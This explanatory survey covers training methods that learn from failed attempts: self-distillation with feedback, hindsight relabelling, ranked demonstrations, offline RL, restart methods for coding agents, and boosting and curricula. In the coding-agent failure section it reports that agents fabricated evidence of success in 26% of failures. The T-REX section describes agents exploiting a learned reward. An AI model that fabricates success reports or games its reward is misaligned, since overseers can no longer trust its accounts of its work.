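In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own diagnosis. It makes an attempt, reads the environment's feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which receives the second attempt's reward. The model is also fine-tuned on successful second attempts with the reflection removed, so it learns to produce the improved answer directly.

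The gains were largest in simple games whose rules the researchers withheld. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B's average reward was 0.87 with this method and 0.06 with ordinary RLVR. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.04. The gains were smaller on questions that required searching for information. The method keeps useful reflections and shows them to the model when it reflects on later failures. This probably helps most when there are hidden rules to write down.

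### Self-distillation with feedback

A second attempt costs as much to generate as the first. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoids it by having the model reconsider the words it has already written:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test.
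2. The same model reads the problem with the feedback added. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the prompt includes that attempt as well.
3. With this information in view, the model computes its probabilities at every token of the original attempt. In this role it is the self-teacher.
4. Training moves the probabilities of the unaided model, the student, towards those of the self-teacher.

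The loss is

loss = Σ KL(p(· | x, y before t) ‖ q(· | x, f, y before t))

where x is the problem, f the feedback and y the attempt, and the sum runs over every token position t. The student's probabilities are p and the self-teacher's are q, which stay fixed during the update. In effect, each possible token v has its own advantage:

A(v) = log [q(v) / p(v)]

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the self-teacher assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit and changes little else. Suppose the student gives the plus sign after `n` a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and the feedback reverses the two. The plus sign then has an advantage of −2.2 and the bracket +2.2.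 A word such as `return`, with a probability of 0.99 either way, has an advantage of zero. GRPO would penalise all these tokens equally.

Qwen3-8B was trained and scored on the same 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO, which matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Half of each problem's tests supplied the training feedback, and the full set determined the score. The result measures how well a model learns a fixed set of problems, so the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without this training, is not on equal terms. On science questions and tool use, where Hübotter and colleagues kept the test problems separate, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Those tasks gave no error messages, so the self-teacher worked from the group's successful attempts.

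SDPO did better than training on written corrections. Fine-tuning on successful solutions that the self-teacher wrote from the feedback reached 42.7% on the programming problems and required twice as much generation as SDPO.

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn before the model first solves a problem. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model. The self-teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these problems, so its guidance can be useful even when it cannot solve the problem itself.

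The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did little better than GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 models and worse with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It also needs a slowly changing teacher. When the self-teacher used the student's latest parameters without smoothing, accuracy reached only 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

### When no attempt succeeds

Much of SDPO's signal comes from successful attempts. In the programming experiment, training reached 39.9% when the self-teacher was given only the test output, 42.6% when it was given only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it was given both. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed only one attempt per problem, so there was never a successful one to borrow, and SDPO's accuracy on a financial labelling task dropped substantially.

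RESD is based on the argument that an error message shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. The model first writes a diagnosis of each failed attempt, then adds any general lesson to a "playbook" that is included in later self-teacher prompts. When it reviews a new failure, the model also marks each lesson as helpful or harmful, and the method deletes lessons with at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones.

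The largest gain came on a task that requires writing programs in an unfamiliar miniature language. With one attempt per training problem, a version of SDPO reached 0.6% accuracy on new problems and RESD reached 35.8%. An unfamiliar language is a favourable case because a few rules cause many of the failures, so a lesson from one failure applies to many others. RESD also improved faster at first than GRPO, which had eight times as many attempts, though Zhang and colleagues expect reward-based training to remain useful once successes are common.

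### Which step does the feedback concern?

Feedback can also draw attention away from the real mistake. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that invents a customer's details and enters them in a lookup tool. The system replies only that it cannot find the user. A self-teacher that sees this reply mostly penalizes the invented details, although the real mistake was using the tool at all.

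Showing the self-teacher a complete successful attempt lowered the agent's success on simulated retail tasks from 27.2% without training to 22.5%. The self-teacher had access to the later steps of the successful attempt and favoured actions that matched it, even where they made no sense in the student's own conversation.

In Liu and colleagues' method, HINT, the model reads the whole finished attempt and writes a short diagnosis for each turn. The self-teacher is then given only the diagnosis for the turn it is evaluating. Success rose to 34.9%, compared with 33.2% for GRPO, which used eight times as many attempts and about twice the computing time. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. Fine-tuning directly on the corrected actions in the diagnoses reached only 29.1%. This is probably because fine-tuning also trains the model to copy the bad corrections, while a bad diagnosis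 in HINT only distorts the self-teacher's probabilities for one turn.

The wording of the diagnosis may matter less than its position. Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on financial problems. Shown the right answer, the model marks the first faulty step in its failed solution. The method cuts the solution just before that step and gives the self-teacher a critique. This raised accuracy on 238 hard test problems by 3.0 points, or about seven problems. The gain was 3.4 points when every critique was replaced with "Your mistake is conceptual". Critiques from a model six times as large gave no significant further improvement.

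A different response is to teach the model what feedback to expect. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss that trains the model to predict the environment's reply to each action. An agent that can predict "user not found" has learned something about how the system works, and so has the self-teacher, because it shares the agent's parameters. With Qwen3-8B, this method beat SDPO by 6.4 points and GRPO by 4.1 on the retail tasks, without using any rewards.

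### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that a student improves by moving towards a self-teacher that performs better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that this need not hold. They describe a choice among three answers: an excellent one with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.5 and a bad one with 0. The following numbers are made up to show the effect:

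| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Student after a small SDPO step | 0.075 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.438 |
| Student after a small cross-entropy step | 0.095 | 0.725 | 0.18 | 0.458 |

The idealised SDPO step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a small power (here 0.1), and then rescales. The mediocre answer loses much of its probability because the teacher rarely gives it. The bad answer starts out three times as likely as the excellent one and gains more of the lost probability, so the average reward falls. The average reward would recover if the student fully matched the teacher's probabilities, but in SDPO the teacher changes as the student does.

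Agrawal and colleagues instead use cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) log p(v), which weights each token by the teacher's probability. A small idealised step then moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the average reward also moves towards the teacher's. Their method, DistIL, also gives early tokens credit for disagreements that arise later in the attempt, which SDPO's update does not do. They report better results than SDPO and GRPO in science, coding and mathematics. SDPO's results on biology questions fell sharply after about 100 training steps.

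The guarantee still requires a self-teacher that earns more reward than the student on average. Misleading feedback can break that condition.

### Teachers that already know the answer

Some self-distillation methods show the self-teacher a full worked solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested what this adds, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. The solution clearly helped the self-teacher solve problems. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 1% to 64% on math problems where twelve earlier attempts had all failed, although many of its answers relied heavily on the supplied text.

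Solving a problem is different from spotting a mistake in someone else's solution. When asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, self-teachers given the worked solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Training uses the self-teacher's probabilities rather than its verdicts, so Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the probabilities help choose between ways of continuing after an error. The probabilities helped reliably only for the smallest model.

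The students still improved, but mostly not because of the solution. The largest gains came when a self-teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered with thinking mode off. At 4 billion parameters, students trained by a thinking self-teacher scored 15.2 points higher on competition mathematics when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. The gap was 8.6 points at 8 billion parameters and close to zero at 1.7 billion. The student apparently learned to do without thinking mode what the model could already do with it. The finding does not transfer directly to SDPO, whose self-teacher reads test results and the student's own successes, but it shows why such methods need a control in which the self-teacher gets no extra information.

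A self-teacher that is given the answer also has little need to express doubt, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" or "maybe", and the student learns to leave them out. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress these words, and warns that models may then give wrong answers confidently.

SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues count as a benefit. In their example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, went in circles and got a chemistry question wrong, while the SDPO model answered it correctly in a seventh of the length. Shorter answers are probably worse only if the doubts they leave out were leading to corrections. Negative Self-Distillation, whose teachers never see the answer, made words like "Wait" more common.

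## How can an agent reuse attempts that missed their goal?

An agent, whether a robot or a language model, takes actions that change its surroundings. A failed attempt records what each action led to, and some of those actions may have been right. Self-distillation with feedback corrects an attempt word by word, but developers can also reuse whole stretches of behaviour. They can count an attempt towards a different goal, rank attempts by quality, join parts of different attempts, return to a point before the mistake, or have the agent start again knowing what went wrong.

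### Counting a miss as a hit on another goal

A hockey player who shoots to the right of the net has still learned how to hit a target further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a training method, HER.

The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" starts with a random row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and a random target row. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent almost never reaches the target. The agent learns action values, which estimate the total future reward if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. If every step of every attempt earns −1, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

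HER stores each step twice, once with the original target and once with the row of bits the agent reached as the target. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111, flips the first and third bits, and ends at 1010. With the original target, both steps earn −1. With 1010 as the target, the second step earns 0, so the agent has an example of success. Because the network takes the target as an input, it can learn to flip bits that differ from the target, and apply that rule to targets it has never reached. The agent solved the task for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

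The relabelled record is accurate because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box, rewarding it only for success. They found that relabelling was crucial to training on these tasks, and the trained agents worked on a physical robot without further training.

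HER needs a goal that a developer can restate to fit the result. This is easy for a box on a table, because any position can be a goal. In the coat problem, a developer could relabel the attempt that stopped at 60, because 60 is the correct answer to "What does the coat cost after the cut?" The attempts that ended at 80 rest on a false idea about percentages, and changing the question would not correct that reasoning. To reuse a failed software patch, somebody would have to describe a task that it solves, and that task may not be worth learning. SERA does something similar when its teacher model changes a program first and describes the change afterwards.

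### Learning what "better" means from ranked attempts

Attempts that all fall short may still differ in quality. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained a network to predict a reward for each state so that better attempts get higher totals. Their method, T-REX, minimises this loss for each pair of attempts:

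loss = −log [exp(R_better) / (exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse))]

Here R is the sum of the predicted rewards over an attempt. The loss is 0.69 when the two totals are equal and 0.13 when the better attempt's total is higher by 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the predicted reward.

Suppose a simulated robot makes three clumsy attempts that cover 1, 2 and 3 metres. A reward that rises with distance explains their order. An agent that maximises this reward will try to go further than 3 metres, while one that copies the best attempt will aim only to match it. Older methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly ideal, which limits the agent to roughly the demonstrator's performance.

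On eight Atari video games, T-REX beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven. These are some of the scores, each from the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The extrapolation fails when the predicted reward stops tracking the real one outside the range of the demonstrations. In Pong, the network learned to predict higher rewards for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, a more complex game, the agent scored nothing. The Q*bert score is misleading because the predicted reward extrapolated poorly and the agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

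Moderate errors in the ranking do less damage. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated mistakes in up to about 15% of the pairs. When paid workers ranked videos of the Atari games, they were only 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Ranking takes human effort, and some attempts are too alike to rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. D-REX trains an agent to copy unranked demonstrations, then replaces a share of the agent's actions with random ones (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on Atari games). It ranks attempts with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranking to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the demonstrations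 averaged 3.7.

They also proved a condition that guarantees an agent will beat the average demonstration, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

best possible score − average demonstration score > d + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and d measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from the best agent's. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 200ε, so even if d is zero, the demonstrations must fall short of the best score by more than 2 if ε is 0.01. Poor demonstrations leave more room for improvement, but they also cover fewer of the situations a good agent gets into, so the learned reward is more likely to be wrong there.

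*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises both methods for fixing the reward first and then training an agent that may reach states absent from the demonstrations. It also questions D-REX's assumption that performance always declines steadily as noise increases. In a complex task, for example, the first few random actions might ruin an attempt completely, so further noise would give no useful ranking.

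### Joining parts of different attempts

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of stored attempts, without letting it act. Suppose one attempt goes from A to B to C and fails, and another goes from D to B to the goal and earns a reward of 1. The usual rule for learning action values is

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The step from B to the goal has a value of 1 and the step from B to C has a value of 0. With γ at 0.9, the step from A to B has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that starts at A will therefore go to B and then to the goal, a route that neither attempt took. This is called stitching. Rejection sampling would have deleted the step from A to B along with the rest of the failed attempt, while an agent that copied both attempts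 would turn towards C half the time.

Taking the maximum can also make the agent overvalue steps that no attempt has tried. Suppose that B has another exit, to E, which neither attempt used. The network still produces a value for it, and that value might mistakenly be 1.5. The rule then raises the value of the step from A to B to 1.35, and the agent learns to head for E. An agent that could act would try E and correct the error, but an offline agent can't try new steps.

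*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the loss that lowers the values of the actions the agent would choose and raises those of the actions in the data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty mostly affects untried actions with high values, because the ordinary loss holds the values of recorded actions in place. In the example, the value of going to E falls, while the recorded reward of 1 keeps the value of going to the goal steady. With a suitable penalty weight, the estimate becomes a lower bound on the true value of the agent's behaviour. However, the agent also avoids untried actions that would have worked.

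Whether this beats plain imitation depends on the task and the data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best agent when no attempt can earn more than 1. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, they are:

imitation: (C − 1) × H / 2 + S × H / N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H / N) + C × S × H / N

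N is the number of stored steps, S is the number of states, and H is the number of steps over which rewards matter. C measures how well the data cover what the best agent would do, and equals 1 when the data come from that agent. If H is 100 and C is 1.01, the first term for imitation is 0.5, or half the maximum reward, and more data do not reduce it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as N grows. When C is 1, the first term for imitation disappears, and without further assumptions about the task, no offline method has a better worst case than imitation.

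Kumar and colleagues concluded that offline reinforcement learning has the advantage over imitation on long tasks with noisy data. Even with expert data, it can do better when rewards come only at the end or when few states require one particular action. With careful tuning, their experiments on mazes, simulated robots and Atari games supported this. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, and in one, imitation did better when developers could test only a few trained agents.

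Stitching also requires attempts that pass through the same state, or through states that the network treats as similar. Coding agents' attempts seldom overlap this way, because the state includes every file and the whole conversation so far.

### Why failed coding attempts are hard to reuse

A developer could keep the good part of a single failed coding attempt by finding where it went wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for that point in 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks, 1,184 of which failed. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed attempt. The attempts came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best, so the proportions may have changed since.

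Half of the failed attempts had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16, and the median failed attempt lasted 27 steps. The agent often had very little time to recover, and in about four attempts in ten, recovery became impossible at the same step as the decisive error.

In one attempt, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake became apparent only at step 23, when a command returned an error because the folder was not a code repository. Removing the step with the error message would not repair this attempt, because the cause lies 21 steps earlier.

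About 58% of decisive errors came from misusing information that the agent already had or could have checked, and 33% came from a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause was acting on an unverified assumption, at 31%. Successful attempts also contained errors, with at least one in 71% of them. But in 92% of the successful attempts, the agent responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

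A language model that read only the task's requirements and the steps so far detected just 28.8% of the attempts that were already beyond recovery, and it rarely gave a warning in advance. In 26% of the failures, the agent also fabricated evidence of success, so an agent's final report is unreliable evidence of what happened.

"Beyond recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover in that attempt. A different continuation from the same step might have succeeded.

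### Restarting from a saved point

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, let a coding agent try other continuations. Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine, and after every turn the system saves the changes to the disk together with the conversation up to that point. If the attempt fails, the method works as follows:

1. The same model reads the failed attempt and the test results, and writes an analysis of what went wrong.
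2. It picks earlier turns to return to and writes a replacement for each of those turns.
3. The system restores the saved files and conversation, carries out the replacement turn, and lets the agent continue without further guidance.
4. If every continuation fails, the model reviews the new failures and tries once more.

There are up to four continuations in the first round and three in the second. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the share of tasks solved in percent was:

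| Model | One attempt | Four fresh attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens, as a share of four attempts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 92.0 | 98.2 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 48% |

The comparison favours SPROUT because its model reads the results of the tests that decide the score, while the fresh attempts get no feedback. This information accounts for much of the gain. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share fell from 85.8% to 53.1% when the model was told only that the attempt had failed, and to 49.6% when the agent resumed from the saved point without a replacement turn. Both reduced versions also ran about half as many continuations, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, saving the state does not seem to help much unless the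 agent also knows what to do differently.

Reviewing more often helped more than trying more continuations at once. With at most eight continuations, eight rounds of one solved 91.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% for one round of eight, and used fewer tokens. But the rounds have to run one after another.

Liu and colleagues also used SPROUT to train Qwen3.8-27B. Each group has two fresh attempts and three continuations of each. If both fresh attempts fail, guided continuations may still succeed, so the method can learn from tasks on which GRPO would make no update. A successful continuation reinforces both its own steps and those it inherited from the failed attempt. The training text omits the analysis, so the model learns to make the corrective move without it.

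| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 |

SPROUT beat GRPO by an average of 13.9 points, but GRPO was a weak baseline because it left the model worse than before training on two of the three benchmarks. On DeepSWE, SPROUT improved on the untrained model by 3.5 points, or about four tasks. It also cut the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours.

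The method assumes that the system can restore everything the agent changed. Liu and colleagues ensured this by banning background processes, so that all lasting changes were on the disk. An agent that sends emails or changes an outside database could not return to an earlier state this way.

### Starting again with the failed patch in view

In *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), when a patch fails its tests, the system resets the code to its original state and gives the agent the failed patch and the test output for a second attempt. This avoids having to search for the decisive error, and the reset removes any hidden damage to the files.

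Training starts with eight attempts per task, and each failure leads to one second attempt. All the attempts form a single group, and each keeps its own reward. If three of the eight first attempts succeed and two of the five second attempts succeed, the group has 13 attempts and five successes. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, which gives +0.67 for each success and −0.42 for each failure before scaling. A failed first attempt keeps its negative advantage even if the second attempt succeeds.

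Results for Qwen3.5-4B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in percent, were:

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two | Failures recovered with feedback | Failures recovered by a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| FC-SWE | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 17.0 |

The last two columns show that feedback on a failure can make recovery less likely. The untrained model and the GRPO model recovered more often when they simply tried again than when they were given the failed patch and test output. Only the model trained on such second attempts benefited from the feedback, and only when it included the test output. With the failed patch alone, that model recovered 15.7% of failures, fewer than with no information about the failure. A failed patch without an explanation may lead the model to repeat the same mistake.

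With up to eleven attempts, the FC-SWE model solved 70.7% of the tasks and the GRPO model 67.3%. These figures depend on access to the official tests between attempts, which a user with a new problem would not have. Liufu and colleagues also chose which saved version of the model to report partly by its score on 100 of the 500 test tasks, which may slightly inflate its reported score.

### Recovering tasks on which every attempt failed

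Rejection sampling drops the tasks that a model never solves. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also left out the tasks that its teacher models always solved.

*FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model's failed attempts to try to solve the same tasks. The teacher, Kimi K2.6, made five attempts at each of 2,401 software tasks and failed all five on 832 of them. For each of the 832, the teacher read its failed attempts, the test output and the known correct patch, then wrote a "skill", a short general procedure with common pitfalls and an order of investigation, such as checking every place that uses a renamed item. A second model rejected any skill that would let a reader reconstruct the patch. The teacher then made five more attempts with the skill in view. The method removed the skill from the first successful attempt and added that attempt to the student's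 fine-tuning data.

Lv and colleagues compared this with five more attempts without help and five with a hint about the specific bug. The last two columns give the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved at the first attempt, in percent:

| Treatment of the 832 tasks | Tasks recovered | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | – | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Five more attempts | 119 | 63.0 | 66.4 |
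| Five attempts with a hint | 352 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Five attempts with a skill | 218 | 66.2 | 67.2 |

Hints recovered the most tasks but did not produce the best student. Lv and colleagues attribute this to skills being more general, and tested this by giving the teacher guidance written for a different task in the same codebase. Skills kept 59.3% of their recoveries, and hints kept 20.8%. An attempt that succeeds because of a hint may go straight to the bug, so a student cannot learn from it how to find other bugs.

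The smaller student gained 6.6 points compared with leaving the tasks out, and 3.2 points compared with making more attempts. The larger student gained 0.8 points over making more attempts. On a test in several programming languages, the two approaches tied at the first attempt. FailForge also depends on the correct patch, which exists for tasks built from past software fixes but not for unsolved problems. Without the patch, the smaller student scored 64.2%. Even with it, 614 of the 832 tasks remained unsolved.

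## Should training concentrate on the examples a model gets wrong?

A model's mistakes can be useful even if nobody trains on its wrong answers. In ordinary supervised learning, every example comes with its right answer, so a developer can give more weight to the examples the model gets wrong. Whether this helps depends on why the model gets them wrong.

### Giving mistakes more weight

AdaBoost, a boosting method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, is the classic way to concentrate training on the examples a model gets wrong. It combines many weak classifiers, such as rules that test a single feature, into a strong one. Each classifier answers +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of F(x), the weighted sum of their answers. For an example x with the right answer y, also +1 or −1, the loss is exp(−y × F(x)), and the example's weight in training the next classifier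 is its share of the total loss.

Adding a classifier multiplies the loss of each example it gets right by e^(−α) and the loss of each one it gets wrong by e^α. If the wrong examples hold a share ε of the weight, the total loss is multiplied by

(1 − ε) e^(−α) + ε e^α

This is smallest when α = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε). With that vote, and after rescaling so that the weights sum to one, an example with weight w ends up with

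w / (2ε) if the classifier got it wrong

w / (2(1 − ε)) if the classifier got it right

Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.10 each, and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then ε is 0.3 and α is 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example rises to 0.10 / 0.6 = 0.167, and the weight of each of the others falls to 0.10 / 1.4 = 0.071. The three misclassified examples now hold half the total weight. After every round, the examples that the newest classifier got wrong hold half the weight, so that classifier would do no better than guessing on the reweighted examples, and the next one has to learn something different.

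Each round with an ε of 0.3 multiplies the total loss by 0.917. The share of training examples that the combined classifier gets wrong can't exceed the average loss, so after 50 such rounds that share is at most 1.3%. This guarantee covers only the training examples, and it assumes that every new classifier still does better than guessing.

Some methods for training neural networks use a version of this rule. In hard example mining, the model computes its loss on many candidates and trains only on those with the highest loss. Shrivastava and colleagues used it in 2016 for object detection, where an image contains thousands of candidate regions, most of them background.

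The focal loss, which Facebook researchers introduced in 2017 for the same task, keeps every region but shrinks the loss on easy ones:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the right answer, and γ is usually 2. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 100,000 background regions and 0.1 on 100 difficult ones. The background regions make up 98% of the total under the ordinary loss, −log p, but 36% under the focal loss with γ = 2.

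The ordinary loss already gives more weight to mistakes to some extent, since its push on the right answer's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. GLOW, the weighting method for wrong solutions described earlier, gives more weight to examples whose loss has stopped falling, rather than to those whose loss is high.

### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning takes the opposite approach. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a model should start with easy examples and add harder ones later, as schools do. *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)* (Singh and Guggilam, 2025) restates their formal definition. At step t, training draws each example with a probability proportional to its natural frequency times a weight W_t. The mixture must become more varied over time, no example's weight may fall, and the final mixture must match the original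 data distribution. AdaBoost breaks the rule against falling weights because it lowers the weight of every example the classifier gets right.

Self-paced learning, which M. Pawan Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, lets the model decide what is easy. Training minimises

Σ v × L − λ Σ v

where L is an example's loss and v is 1 if training includes the example and 0 if it does not. The best choice is to include exactly those examples with a loss below λ. With losses of 0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.0, a λ of 1 admits the first two examples and a λ of 2 admits the first three. The developer raises λ until everything is in. Hard example mining and self-paced learning therefore rank examples by the same number and start from opposite ends.

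Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test both easiest-first and hardest-first training. They scored each image's difficulty by how consistently models that had not trained on it labelled it correctly. They then started training on part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, in easiest-first, hardest-first or random order. The random order was a control, since any benefit from it would come from the growing training set and not from the ranking.

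On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled photographs, the order of the examples made no significant difference in training of normal length. Many schedules beat the average of 540 ordinary runs, but the best of hundreds of schedules will usually beat an average by luck. When Wu and colleagues compared the schedules with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, none was significantly better.

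There were two exceptions, and both favoured easy examples:

- With 1,760 or 352 training steps in place of 35,200, starting with easy images beat ordinary training, and the advantage grew as the time shrank. Starting with hard images did not help.
- When Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, starting with easy images won by a large margin at every noise level. At 20% and 60%, the best schedules amounted to never using the mislabelled images at all.

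Results on larger sets of food photographs followed the same pattern. However, the difficulty scores were fixed before training, so the experiments do not cover methods that update their choice of examples as the model learns.

A much smaller test with a language model also found that the order of examples had little effect on peak performance. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a model to write neural-network designs. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three steps of the curriculum and clearly lost at one (0.258 against 0.322). But random order was less stable. In one run, all fifteen designs the model generated at the seventh pass through the data failed, which never happened with the curriculum.

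### Mislabelled and unlearnable examples

The main danger in concentrating on mistakes is that some of them come from wrong labels. If one of the three examples that AdaBoost's first classifier missed is mislabelled, a good second classifier will miss it again. Suppose it also misses one example that the first got right. The weighted error is then 0.167 + 0.071 = 0.238, and after two rounds the mislabelled example, one of ten, has 0.167 / 0.476 = 0.35 of the total weight.

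Dietterich found in 2000 that bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the data regardless of earlier errors, did much better than AdaBoost when many training labels were wrong. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that, for AdaBoost and a broad class of similar methods, there are datasets that the method learns easily from clean labels, but on which any amount of random label noise can leave it no more accurate than random guessing.

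The same thing happens to neural networks. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, drew large random batches of examples and trained on only the best tenth of each batch, according to various rules. In some runs they also replaced 10% of the labels with random ones. Final accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | Random choice | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
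|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 72 |

If one label in ten is wrong, training on the tenth of examples with the highest loss can mean training almost entirely on mislabeled ones. Even on clean CIFAR-100, this rule did worse than random selection. Mindermann and colleagues attribute that partly to outliers, unusual images that resemble little in the test set.

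Some developers do the opposite and exclude the examples the model gets most wrong. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a study of classifying sentences by difficulty, drops the quarter of examples with the highest loss at each pass through the data, and treats those it drops every time as noise. This protects the model from bad labels, but it can also remove correctly labeled examples that are merely hard, because loss alone cannot distinguish the two.

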